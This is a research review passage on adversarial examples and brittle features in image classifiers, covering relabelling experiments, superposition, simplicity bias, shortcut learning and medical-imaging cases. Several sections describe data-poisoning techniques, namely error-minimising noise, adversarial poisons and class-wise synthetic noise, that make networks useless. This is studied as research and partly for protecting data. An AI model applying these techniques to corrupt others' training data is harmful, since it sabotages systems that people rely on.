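The relabelling results show that some adversarial perturbations alter useful features, not that they all do. Nakkiran devised an attack that avoids altering useful features. It uses the network under attack, f, together with ten others, f_1 to f_10, of the same design but trained from different random starting weights. Each step changes the image so as to lower

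L(f, x, t) + the average over i of L(f_i, x, y).

The first term moves f's prediction towards the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions on the true class. A pattern that all the networks use can't satisfy both terms, so the attack has to exploit peculiarities of f.

With perturbations of length up to 2.5, this attack fooled f on 99.3% of images, about as often as the standard attack did. But only 1.7% of these perturbations also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then used the new perturbations to build a training set with fixed targets. The resulting network gave clean test images their true label only 2.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the standard attack. It gave them the next label in the list 70.8% of the time, so it had learned to classify images by their visible content but with the wrong labels.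 Crawford and colleagues also found low accuracy on true labels with this method, at 7.8% for fixed targets and 11.3% for random ones.

The data in Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Black and white pixel values differ by 2, and a simple linear rule still separates the images when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by only 0.01 could then flip its answer on almost every test image, whereas a network stopped after one epoch was robust. The fully trained network was brittle because memorising the wrong labels required it to change its output sharply between very similar images. Its adversarial examples therefore exploit patterns specific to individual training samples.

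Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing the flaws of individual networks won't remove the vulnerability to adversarial examples if useful non-robust features also exist. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from such features. They also point out that in Nakkiran's experiment, the perturbations that didn't fool other networks were useless for training.

This fits an earlier test by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained five network designs on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that did better on clean test images after this training were also the ones whose standard versions were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. If several networks rely on the same useful pattern, a perturbation that reverses it should fool all of them. A correlation across five designs is limited evidence, but Nakkiran changed how well the perturbations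 transferred and found the predicted effect on learning.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises another objection, about where the second network's information comes from. It describes the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors and shows that perturbations aren't necessary. A network trained on unaltered images with only wrong labels also generalised to the original test set. One interpretation is that the second network learns from the first, as in distillation, where one network learns to imitate another.

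Engstrom and colleagues agree that the perturbations carry information from the first network, and argue that this supports their case. Suppose a network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field as a frog. A second network trained on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognize real photographs of frogs. If the first network's mistakes had come from patterns unrelated to the true classes, the second would have learned nothing useful from them. The second network's accuracy on test images therefore shows whether the information it learned from the first is true of the data.

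Nakkiran also noted that the relabelling result implies a way to ruin a network's test accuracy by perturbing correctly labelled training images.

### Sorting adversarial examples

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues estimate how common each is by using four additional networks of the same design as the one under attack. They average the four networks' predicted class probabilities for the original image and do the same for the perturbed one. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, between the two averages, and divide it by the typical distance between unaltered images from the two classes involved.

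A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the additional networks' predictions as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation fooled only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues call this an adversarial bug. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 images that scored below 0.10.

| Largest change per value | Standard network | Robust network |
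|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations against the standard network mostly exploited bugs, while those of 8/255 almost always changed features that other networks also use. This would be expected if changing a shared feature takes a larger perturbation than exploiting a bug in one network. The counts include only successful attacks, which were much less common at 1/255, where the network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly.

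Random changes to the image also distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues applied the mirroring, cropping, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their true class. This makes sense if the network learned to recognise useful features despite such changes, whereas a bug depends on the exact pixel values.

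The two weaknesses also responded differently to a change in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in loss, reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per value needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore seems to remove bugs without making the network use more robust features.

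The score assumes that networks trained from different starting weights share only what they have learned from the data, but they could also share quirks of their common design. The retraining results are therefore important support, because they show that perturbations which don't transfer are also poor training data. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably form a continuum.

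### The argument from superposition

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores its features. A hidden layer with n neurons can represent more than n features by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, Henighan and colleagues' network stored five features in two numbers. The overlap makes features interfere with each other. If feature i has strength a_i and direction f_i, it adds a_i · ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ to the apparent strength of feature j, where ⟨f_i, f_j⟩ is the inner product of the two directions.

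This usually does little harm, because few features are active at once and a negative bias can suppress the small false signals. But an adversary can activate many overlapping features at once. For example, if a hundred features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1 and each increase by 0.05, they add 0.5 to "cat", although none of them changes much. The arithmetic is the same as for the weak coordinates, but here the small contributions needn't have anything to do with cats.

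*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, but left open how much superposition matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

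Gorton and Lewis couldn't vary superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image network, so they relied on indirect signs. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of standard ones. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although a single-step attack left it almost unchanged. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the network's vulnerability superposition explains.

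They attribute the relabelling result to interfering combinations of useful circuits in the perturbations, but they don't test this. For a second network to classify real cats correctly, the features in the perturbations must either occur in real images of cats or overlap with "cat" in the second network much as they do in the first. Interference peculiar to one network would produce examples like Nakkiran's, which couldn't teach the second network the true classes. So superposition may explain why so many small changes add up, and this explanation is consistent with the evidence that some of those changes alter useful features.

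*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tries to combine the two explanations. It uses 100 synthetic features, 30 with a strength of 6.0 to represent robust features and 70 with a strength of 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while standard training dropped none at two of these levels. However, the network reconstructs its input without any labels, so none of the features is useful in the formal sense. Dropping a weak feature also adds 900 times less squared error than dropping a strong one. The result fits the idea that adversarial training discards non-robust features but provides little evidence about real images.

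### Features that only some learners use

All the relabelling experiments above used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues tested whether other methods can learn from non-robust features as well. They compared supervised learning with three methods that don't need labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
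- Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion learning trains a network to remove noise from an image.

They applied each method to a robust and a non-robust training set, both made from supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, this time with labels, and tested it on natural images. The relative usefulness of a set of features is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy that the same method reaches after training on natural images.

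On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features had a relative usefulness of 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion learning. Robust features had nearly the same relative usefulness with both methods, at 0.880 and 0.861.

Adversarial examples similarly transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not real features. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network will associate it with a class.

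This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Usefulness in the original sense is a correlation between a feature and the label, and it doesn't depend on how a network learns. Li and colleagues instead measure whether a particular method learns the feature. Training without labels doesn't favor a faint pattern merely because it predicts the label. These features also aren't shortcuts in the usual sense, because supervised networks trained on them do well on natural test images.

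The non-robust sets also came from supervised networks, which gave supervised learning an advantage. Li and colleagues made further sets, starting from random noise, using networks trained by the other methods, and the advantage then went to the method that had trained the source network. Training on non-robust features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images with contrastive learning, but only 18.71% with supervised learning, 13.66% with diffusion and 10.09% with masked images. Features from a diffusion network likewise worked best with diffusion learning, although accuracy was only 31.08%.

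Non-robust features can therefore carry over to new data from the same source, but how much they help depends on the learner. A standard network's features were enough for another supervised network to reach 87.68% on CIFAR-10, so their fragility can't explain a fall to chance on ordinary test images. Changing the learning method can lower accuracy almost to chance. With one set of training images, supervised learning reached only 18.71% while contrastive learning reached 60.02%, so the supervised result alone could wrongly suggest that the images held almost nothing to learn.

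## Experiments that plant a brittle feature in the training data

In the relabelling experiments, the brittle features were already in the images, and researchers had to infer from test accuracy which ones a network had used. When researchers add a feature themselves, they know where it is and can change it without changing anything else. They can also choose how well it predicts the label and how easy it is to learn.

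### A simple feature next to a complex one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data with several features that differ in complexity, each sufficient on its own to predict every label. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple functions. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data perfectly using that feature alone. The simplest feature is a single coordinate that lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separates them. In a "slab" coordinate, the labels alternate across five or seven separate regions, so a classifier needs four or six thresholds.

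One of Shah and colleagues' data sets has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates. To find out which ones a trained network uses, they give each test example the linear coordinate of another example, chosen at random, and leave its slab coordinates unchanged. A network that relies only on the linear coordinate then drops to chance accuracy, while one that ignores it does as well as before. They also run the reverse test, randomising all the slab coordinates and keeping the linear one.

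The score measures how well the network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Randomising the linear coordinate gave a score of 0.50, and randomising all 49 slab coordinates gave 1.00. The scores were the same with 249 slab coordinates. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so there was enough data to learn the slabs.

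The image version joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these pairs. Randomising the photographs did not change their outputs, but randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

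Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a small case. The first coordinate of each input equals the label. The second is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or +1, at random, for positive ones, and the rest are noise. After a constant number of gradient steps, a two-layer ReLU network's weights on the first coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the second. The second coordinate averages zero for both labels, so, like a single coordinate in the XOR task, it has no correlation with the label that the first steps could learn. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's margin reaches 1. The first coordinate soon brings the margins to that level, leaving almost no gradient, an extreme form of gradient starvation.

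Relying on one feature makes these networks easier to fool. An adversary has to change only one coordinate, rather than the many it would take to mislead a classifier that averaged over all 50 features. When Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fooled a DenseNet-121 on many of the joined images, 99.3% of it fell on the digits.

None of this lowers accuracy on same-distribution validation data as long as the simple feature predicts every label. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the simple feature, the linear coordinate, a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of the examples, so it could predict only 95% of the labels. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven slabs, still predicted all of them. The table shows the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer of 200 units.

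| Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 99.8% |
| New examples | 94.9% |
| New examples, slabs randomised | 94.6% |
| New examples, linear coordinate randomised | 49.8% |

The linear coordinate could classify about 95% of the training examples correctly, and it did equally well on new examples. The gap of five percentage points arose because the network fitted the ambiguous training examples in some way that did not generalise, presumably with sample-specific patterns, and left the better features unused. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not close the gap.

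The randomisation test measures only the network's output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also studies the joined images and finds that some of the most important features inside trained networks do respond to the photographs.

### Predictivity and availability

Complexity is only one reason a feature may be hard to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that earlier work had often mixed together. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

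Each of their examples starts from two numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c, drawn from normal distributions whose means lie on the label's side of zero. They turn these into an input of 100 numbers:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input, as repeating it across many pixels would, without changing its predictivity at all. They can also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network.

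The two features are correlated, so even the best possible classifier may make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with that classifier. On a grid of n = 900 test points with predicted labels ŷ, they define reliance on the shortcut as

(2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ_i · sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i · sign(z_c,i)| ).

The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's. It is positive if the network relies on the shortcut more than the data justify.

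When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. A large enough difference in availability could outweigh a difference in predictivity. In one setting, the core feature had a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. The best classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, yet the trained networks were biased towards the shortcut, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

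This mistake lowers accuracy only slightly on validation data from the same distribution. The best classifier in that setting is right about 90.7% of the time, and one that uses only the shortcut is right 85% of the time. If the shortcut changes sign in data from a new source, the shortcut-only classifier's accuracy falls to 15%.

Linear networks showed hardly any bias, which seems to conflict with the earlier example of gradient starvation, where a linear classifier favoured the stronger of two features by nine to one. The results probably differ because both features in that example fitted every label. In Hermann's data the classes overlap, so the weights converge to finite values, and a feature that is 64 times as large gets a weight 64 times as small. Hermann and colleagues prove that very wide two-layer networks have no availability bias if they are linear but do if they use ReLU neurons,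 although the proof relies on several approximations.

They also tested ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

How much training data there is matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule p and N examples, the cost that matters is

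L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and one based on shape takes 2,100 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 5,000 examples, and shape is cheaper after that. If a third rule memorises the watermarks of particular sources, takes 12,100 bits and wastes nothing, it becomes the cheapest beyond 100,000 examples. More data then moves the learner from a shortcut to the intended feature and later to another feature that may fail in a new source.

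Marty and colleagues built coloured digits with watermarks to test this, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. By the same reasoning, more examples would never make a network switch to the slabs in Shah's first data set, because the linear coordinate already predicts every label and the slabs could not improve on that.

The bias can also prevent a network from learning a rule at all. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on rules such as the parity of k chosen positions. That work found that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that researchers can construct noisy data sets from which the models fail to learn.

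### Noise that makes training too easy

The planted features in these experiments were large enough for a person to see, but they can also be imperceptible perturbations. Much of the research on imperceptible features aims to protect personal photographs by making changes that people don't notice but that leave a network trained on the photographs useless.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed error-minimising noise. Adversarial training looks for perturbations that raise the loss, whereas this method looks for ones that lower it:

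minimise over the weights w and the perturbations δ: E[ L(x + δ, y; w) ], with no value in δ larger than 8/255.

One method of planting a brittle feature trains a source network briefly on perturbed images, then adjusts the perturbations to lower the network's loss further, and repeats both steps until the error rate is low enough. The perturbed images then go into the training set with their correct labels. Because the loss on these images quickly becomes very small, they should produce almost no gradient. The images still contain all the original information about their labels, but little of it affects the weights of a network trained on them.

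A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.77% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 19.93% when each training image had its own perturbation, and to 16.42% when all images of a class shared one. On 100 classes of ImageNet, shared perturbations lowered accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

The clean test images look the same to a person as the perturbed training images but come from a different source, so this is a failure on shifted validation data. If all images of a class share one perturbation, the network would probably do very well on a validation set held out from the perturbed images, because they contain the same pattern.

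The pattern need not be carefully designed. Huang and colleagues found that adding one random pattern per class also ruined accuracy on clean images, although only after about 15 epochs, so stopping early avoided much of the harm. Adding different random noise to every image did little damage because the noise was not linked to the label.

### Adversarial examples with their original labels

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used ordinary adversarial perturbations instead. They took a network trained on clean images, perturbed every training image to make this network misclassify it, and kept the original label. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on three sets of CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained on clean images.

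| Network | Perturbed training images | The same images, unperturbed | Clean validation images | Clean validation, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.95% | 10.98% | 10.98% | 92.24% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.99% | 6.16% | 6.25% | 94.56% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.99% | 6.80% | 7.03% | 94.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.99% | 7.06% | 7.16% | 94.90% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.94% | 6.15% | 6.11% | 92.31% |

The second and third columns are nearly equal, so ordinary overfitting can't be the explanation. A network that had memorised its training images would do better on them than on new ones, even without the perturbations.

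Most of the accuracies are also below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the networks learned something that systematically misleads them. The experiment reverses the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, who took images of dogs that an attack had pushed towards "cat" and labelled them "cat". Fowl and colleagues kept the label "dog". The new network therefore learned to associate the non-robust features of cats with the label "dog", and it classified clean photographs of cats, which contain the same features, as dogs.

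In the task with one strong and ten thousand weak coordinates, the reversal can be almost complete. Suppose the attack moves every coordinate of each training example by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which reverses the means of the weak coordinates as before, and each example keeps its true label. One gradient step then gives the strong coordinate a weight of 0.84 and each weak coordinate a weight of −0.03. The resulting classifier correctly labels 99.9% of perturbed examples but only 0.3% of clean ones.

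With ten classes, the pattern of errors supports this explanation. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each class towards its own fixed target class, and the new networks confused exactly those pairs. Relabelling the perturbed images with the attacked network's predictions raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean validation images from 6.25% to 75.69%. As a control, they trained on photographs of house numbers from SVHN, also labelled with the attacked network's predictions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower, so the labels alone don't transfer enough of what the attacked network had learned to explain the gain.

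The non-robust features failed here because their relation to the label in the training set was the opposite of that in clean images, not because they were non-robust. The test images were unperturbed, and a network trained on clean data would have used the same features successfully.

Fixed targets mattered even more on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted perturbations lowered this to 36.63%, and those with fixed targets lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted perturbations push most images towards a few of the thousand classes, which makes the perturbations less useful for telling the labels apart.

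Huang and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial perturbations specific to each image did not stop networks from learning. Their attack took 20 steps, whereas the one Fowl and colleagues used took 250 and allowed for data augmentation, which may explain the different results.

### Perturbations that a linear classifier can read

Error-minimising noise and adversarial perturbations are made with opposite aims but have a similar effect. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the two have in common by training very simple classifiers on the perturbations and their labels, without the images. The table shows training accuracy on CIFAR-10.

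| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial perturbations, no fixed target | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial perturbations, fixed target | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable, like the linear coordinate in Shah's data, but the images are not. Simplicity bias would make a network learn the perturbation first, even though it is much fainter than the image.

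To check that separability is enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations without using any images or networks. They picked a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scattered points around it, and turned the coordinates of each point into square patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The typical change per pixel value was 6/255. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise had 13.54% accuracy on clean test images. The noise takes less than three seconds to generate, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. The patches are necessary because noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel lost its effect when training included random cropping and mirroring.

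This synthetic noise has no connection with real cars or cats, so it is a shortcut but not a non-robust feature of natural images. Clean images lack the noise, and accuracy on them is a little above chance. With adversarial perturbations, accuracy is below chance because their patterns do occur in clean images, under other labels. In the earlier task, removing the weak means had the first effect and reversing them had the second.

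Linear separability is sufficient but not necessary for a perturbation to be effective. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) describes effective autoregressive perturbations that a linear classifier fits with only 39.58% training accuracy. All the other kinds tested in the paper were almost perfectly linearly separable.

### What restores accuracy

Every perturbed training image lies within 8/255 of its clean original, so a network that correctly classifies all inputs within that distance of each perturbed image must also classify the originals correctly. This makes adversarial training an obvious remedy. Fowl and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean validation images to 83.01%, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean data. Part of this gap would exist anyway, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.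 Blurring the training images gave only 11.94%, and adding random noise to them gave 6.55%.

Whether adversarial training helps depends on the size of the planted feature. In Shah and colleagues' synthetic tasks, adversarially trained networks still ignored the slabs. Training with perturbations limited to 8/255 probably wouldn't help with the joined images either, because changes that small can't turn a 0 into a 1.

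Someone who plants perturbations can also design them to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) argues that error-minimising noise fails because an adversary can still raise the loss on images that contain it. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after the adversary's worst change, so generating it requires a maximising step as well as the original two minimising steps. More recent results still favour the defence against the older kinds of noise. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a defence called adversarial noising raised accuracy from 9.06% to 72.90% for unlearnable examples and from 10.48% to 76.21% for adversarial perturbations. Both also carried a hidden watermark.

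Pre-training also helps. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, using perturbed CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 61.82% accuracy on clean test images with error-minimising noise and 74.46% with the robust version, compared with 84.10% after training on clean images. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise had practically no effect (55.53% with the noise, 55.73% without). Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the pre-trained layers with random ones.

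In networks trained from scratch, effective perturbations changed the weights very little, as expected if they leave little gradient. The pre-trained network's weights changed about as much as they did on clean data, and its test accuracy rose along with its training accuracy. A feature's availability therefore depends on what the network has already learned. Pre-trained layers make the content of a photograph easy to extract, so the perturbations lose much of their advantage.

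*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) suggests a more specific reason when the early pre-trained layers are frozen. Those layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images and filter out the finer patterns that carry the perturbation.

This protection isn't complete either. Li, Xu and colleagues designed perturbations that override the content of the picture. They first trained a network to give perturbed images their true labels. They then adjusted each class's perturbation until adding it to an image of another class changed the network's answer to the class the perturbation belongs to. With these perturbations in the training data, the pre-trained ResNet-18 scored only 14.40%.

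### How much of the data the planted feature must cover

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers perturbed every training image. Fowl and colleagues also trained on a mix of perturbed and clean CIFAR-10 images and compared the result with training on the clean images alone.

| Share of clean images | Clean images only | Clean and perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.25% |
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
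| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

Including 5,000 clean images alongside 45,000 perturbed ones raised accuracy from 6.25% to 85.34%. The planted feature can't be used to predict the labels of the clean images, so those images keep influencing the weights. The perturbed images contributed almost nothing but did little harm.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) constructs perturbations designed to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Training on a clean half of the data alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the perturbed half lowered this to 69.68%. If the method works as intended, it lowers accuracy by removing label signal from the images rather than by planting a brittle feature.

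Adding synthetic noise to the training images of just one class can ruin accuracy on that class. When Yu and colleagues did this to all the images of one CIFAR-10 class, the network correctly classified 2.7% of clean test images from that class and 94.7% of those from the other classes. Overall accuracy would still be about 85%, so someone who checked only the overall validation score could easily miss the problem.

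A natural brittle feature could have the same effect if it accompanied every training example of a class and was missing from the validation data. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose the feature, its strength and its coverage. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures of simplicity bias all depend on carefully controlled data sets, and distinguishes between the bias's roles in different types of image task.

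## Brittle features on natural held-out images, patients and text

Outside such experiments, researchers do not choose the brittle features, so they have to measure the features' effect on natural data. Studies of medical images, photographs and language models include examples of all three causes of failure: sample-specific patterns, shortcuts, and useful features that mislead a network on some inputs. Few of the researchers set out to distinguish between these causes.

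### Medical images, clean and corrupted

Mouton and colleagues used five sets of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They first trained networks on images relabelled by the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, which leaves adversarial perturbations as the main clue to the label. On unaltered test images, these networks scored well above chance in all five sets, with a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%).

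The target classes were random, so traces of robust features may have contributed to the results, as Goh found with CIFAR-10. This objection is weaker for PneumoniaMNIST, which has only two classes. If every X-ray had to change class, its visible content was always paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on that content would have scored below 50%.

Mouton and colleagues then compared standard and robust networks on ordinary test images and on copies altered by blur, noise, contrast changes or compression.

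| Network | PathMNIST, unaltered | PathMNIST, corrupted | OctMNIST, unaltered | OctMNIST, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |
| Guessing | 11% | 11% | 25% | 25% |

On corrupted retinal scans, the standard network scored less than three points above chance, a difference that could easily be missed with a validation set of a few hundred images. The robust network did better after training on the same scans, so the training data contained plenty of useful information, much of which still applied after the corruption.

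This failure comes from a change of source. The fine patterns predicted the label in clean images but mostly not in corrupted ones, so they acted as shortcuts. The networks trained only on non-robust features lost accuracy in much the same way, and ended up only slightly above chance in four of the five sets. This is one reason to think those features in particular caused the failure. But blur and noise destroy fine detail directly, so they are an especially hard test for such features. A change of scanner or patients might have quite different effects.

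PneumoniaMNIST was the one dataset where the robust network was not the best on corrupted images. The network trained only on non-robust features still did well on those images, even though an adversary could reduce its accuracy to zero. Features can therefore be vulnerable to an adversary and still remain useful when images are corrupted in ordinary ways, at least in some chest X-rays.

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on unaltered images. In most sets, it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points on corrupted images. Based on the figures in the table, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall once more than about 37% of the tissue slides, or 24% of the retinal scans, are corrupted.

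Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one network design on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and that training on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap. They also had no independently collected data, so their results don't show how a network would perform at another hospital.

### Networks that recognise the hospital

The best-known examples date from 2018, when Zech and colleagues described a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an image came from, and 2021, when DeGrave and colleagues described COVID-19 detectors with a similar weakness. Steinmann and colleagues list further cases, including dementia models that relied on image quality. The problem also occurs outside medicine. A model meant to predict the quality of sheet metal from the forces applied to it used production speed instead.

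The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a good predictor of pneumonia. Suppose two hospitals each supply 10,000 X-rays, and 30% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 1% at the second. A network that detects the hospital but doesn't use the lungs gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every X-ray from the second a low one. A common measure of such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a perfectly reversed one.

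On new X-rays from the same two hospitals, this network would have an AUROC of about 0.78. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because it gives every X-ray there the same score. Its AUROC would also be 0.5 at a third hospital whose X-rays it could not tell apart. The training data may well contain signs of pneumonia that would work at any hospital, but the network never used them.

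The failure here is due to a shortcut. A metal token on a scan, like grass behind a cow, is robust to small pixel changes, so adversarial training of the kind Mouton and colleagues used would do little to prevent this failure.

### Photographs that nobody has altered

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues looked for useful features that mislead a network even when the data source stays the same. The table gives their full counts for a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.

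| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.14%) | 5,002 (10.00%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.28%) | 9,787 (19.57%) |

Zhang and colleagues call the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network got right "jammed". They repeated the count with 17 robust networks of several designs, each paired with a standard network of the same design, and the jammed share was always between 3.14% and 5.28%. Even if the standard ResNet-50 got all 2,140 right, its accuracy would rise only from 76.15% to 80.43%. Non-robust features may also have caused some of the 9,787 errors that both networks made, but this kind of failure can't explain a drop to chance accuracy on ordinary photographs.

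The main evidence that fine detail caused the errors is that filtering it out restored up to 31.8% (about 680) of the jammed photographs. But at the same setting, the filter made the standard network misclassify 14.9% (about 4,900) of the photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

Selecting photographs that a network gets wrong could by itself produce the gain on the jammed ones. For some borderline photographs, small changes to the image might make the network right half the time. If researchers collect only the ones it gets wrong, its accuracy on them is 0%. Any small change to those photographs would then bring accuracy back to about 50%, even though nothing was interfering with the network.

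Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for much of the effect. Cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs and enlarging them again, which does not specifically remove fine detail, moved 738 of the 2,140 photographs (34%) out of the jammed group and 873 new ones into it. Some of the 738 left because the robust network became wrong, so the crop corrected the standard network's errors on fewer than 738, but the turnover is large for such a small change. The standard network was also less confident on the jammed photographs (52% on average) than on the 5,002 that only it got right (66%), as expected if many of its errors were close calls.

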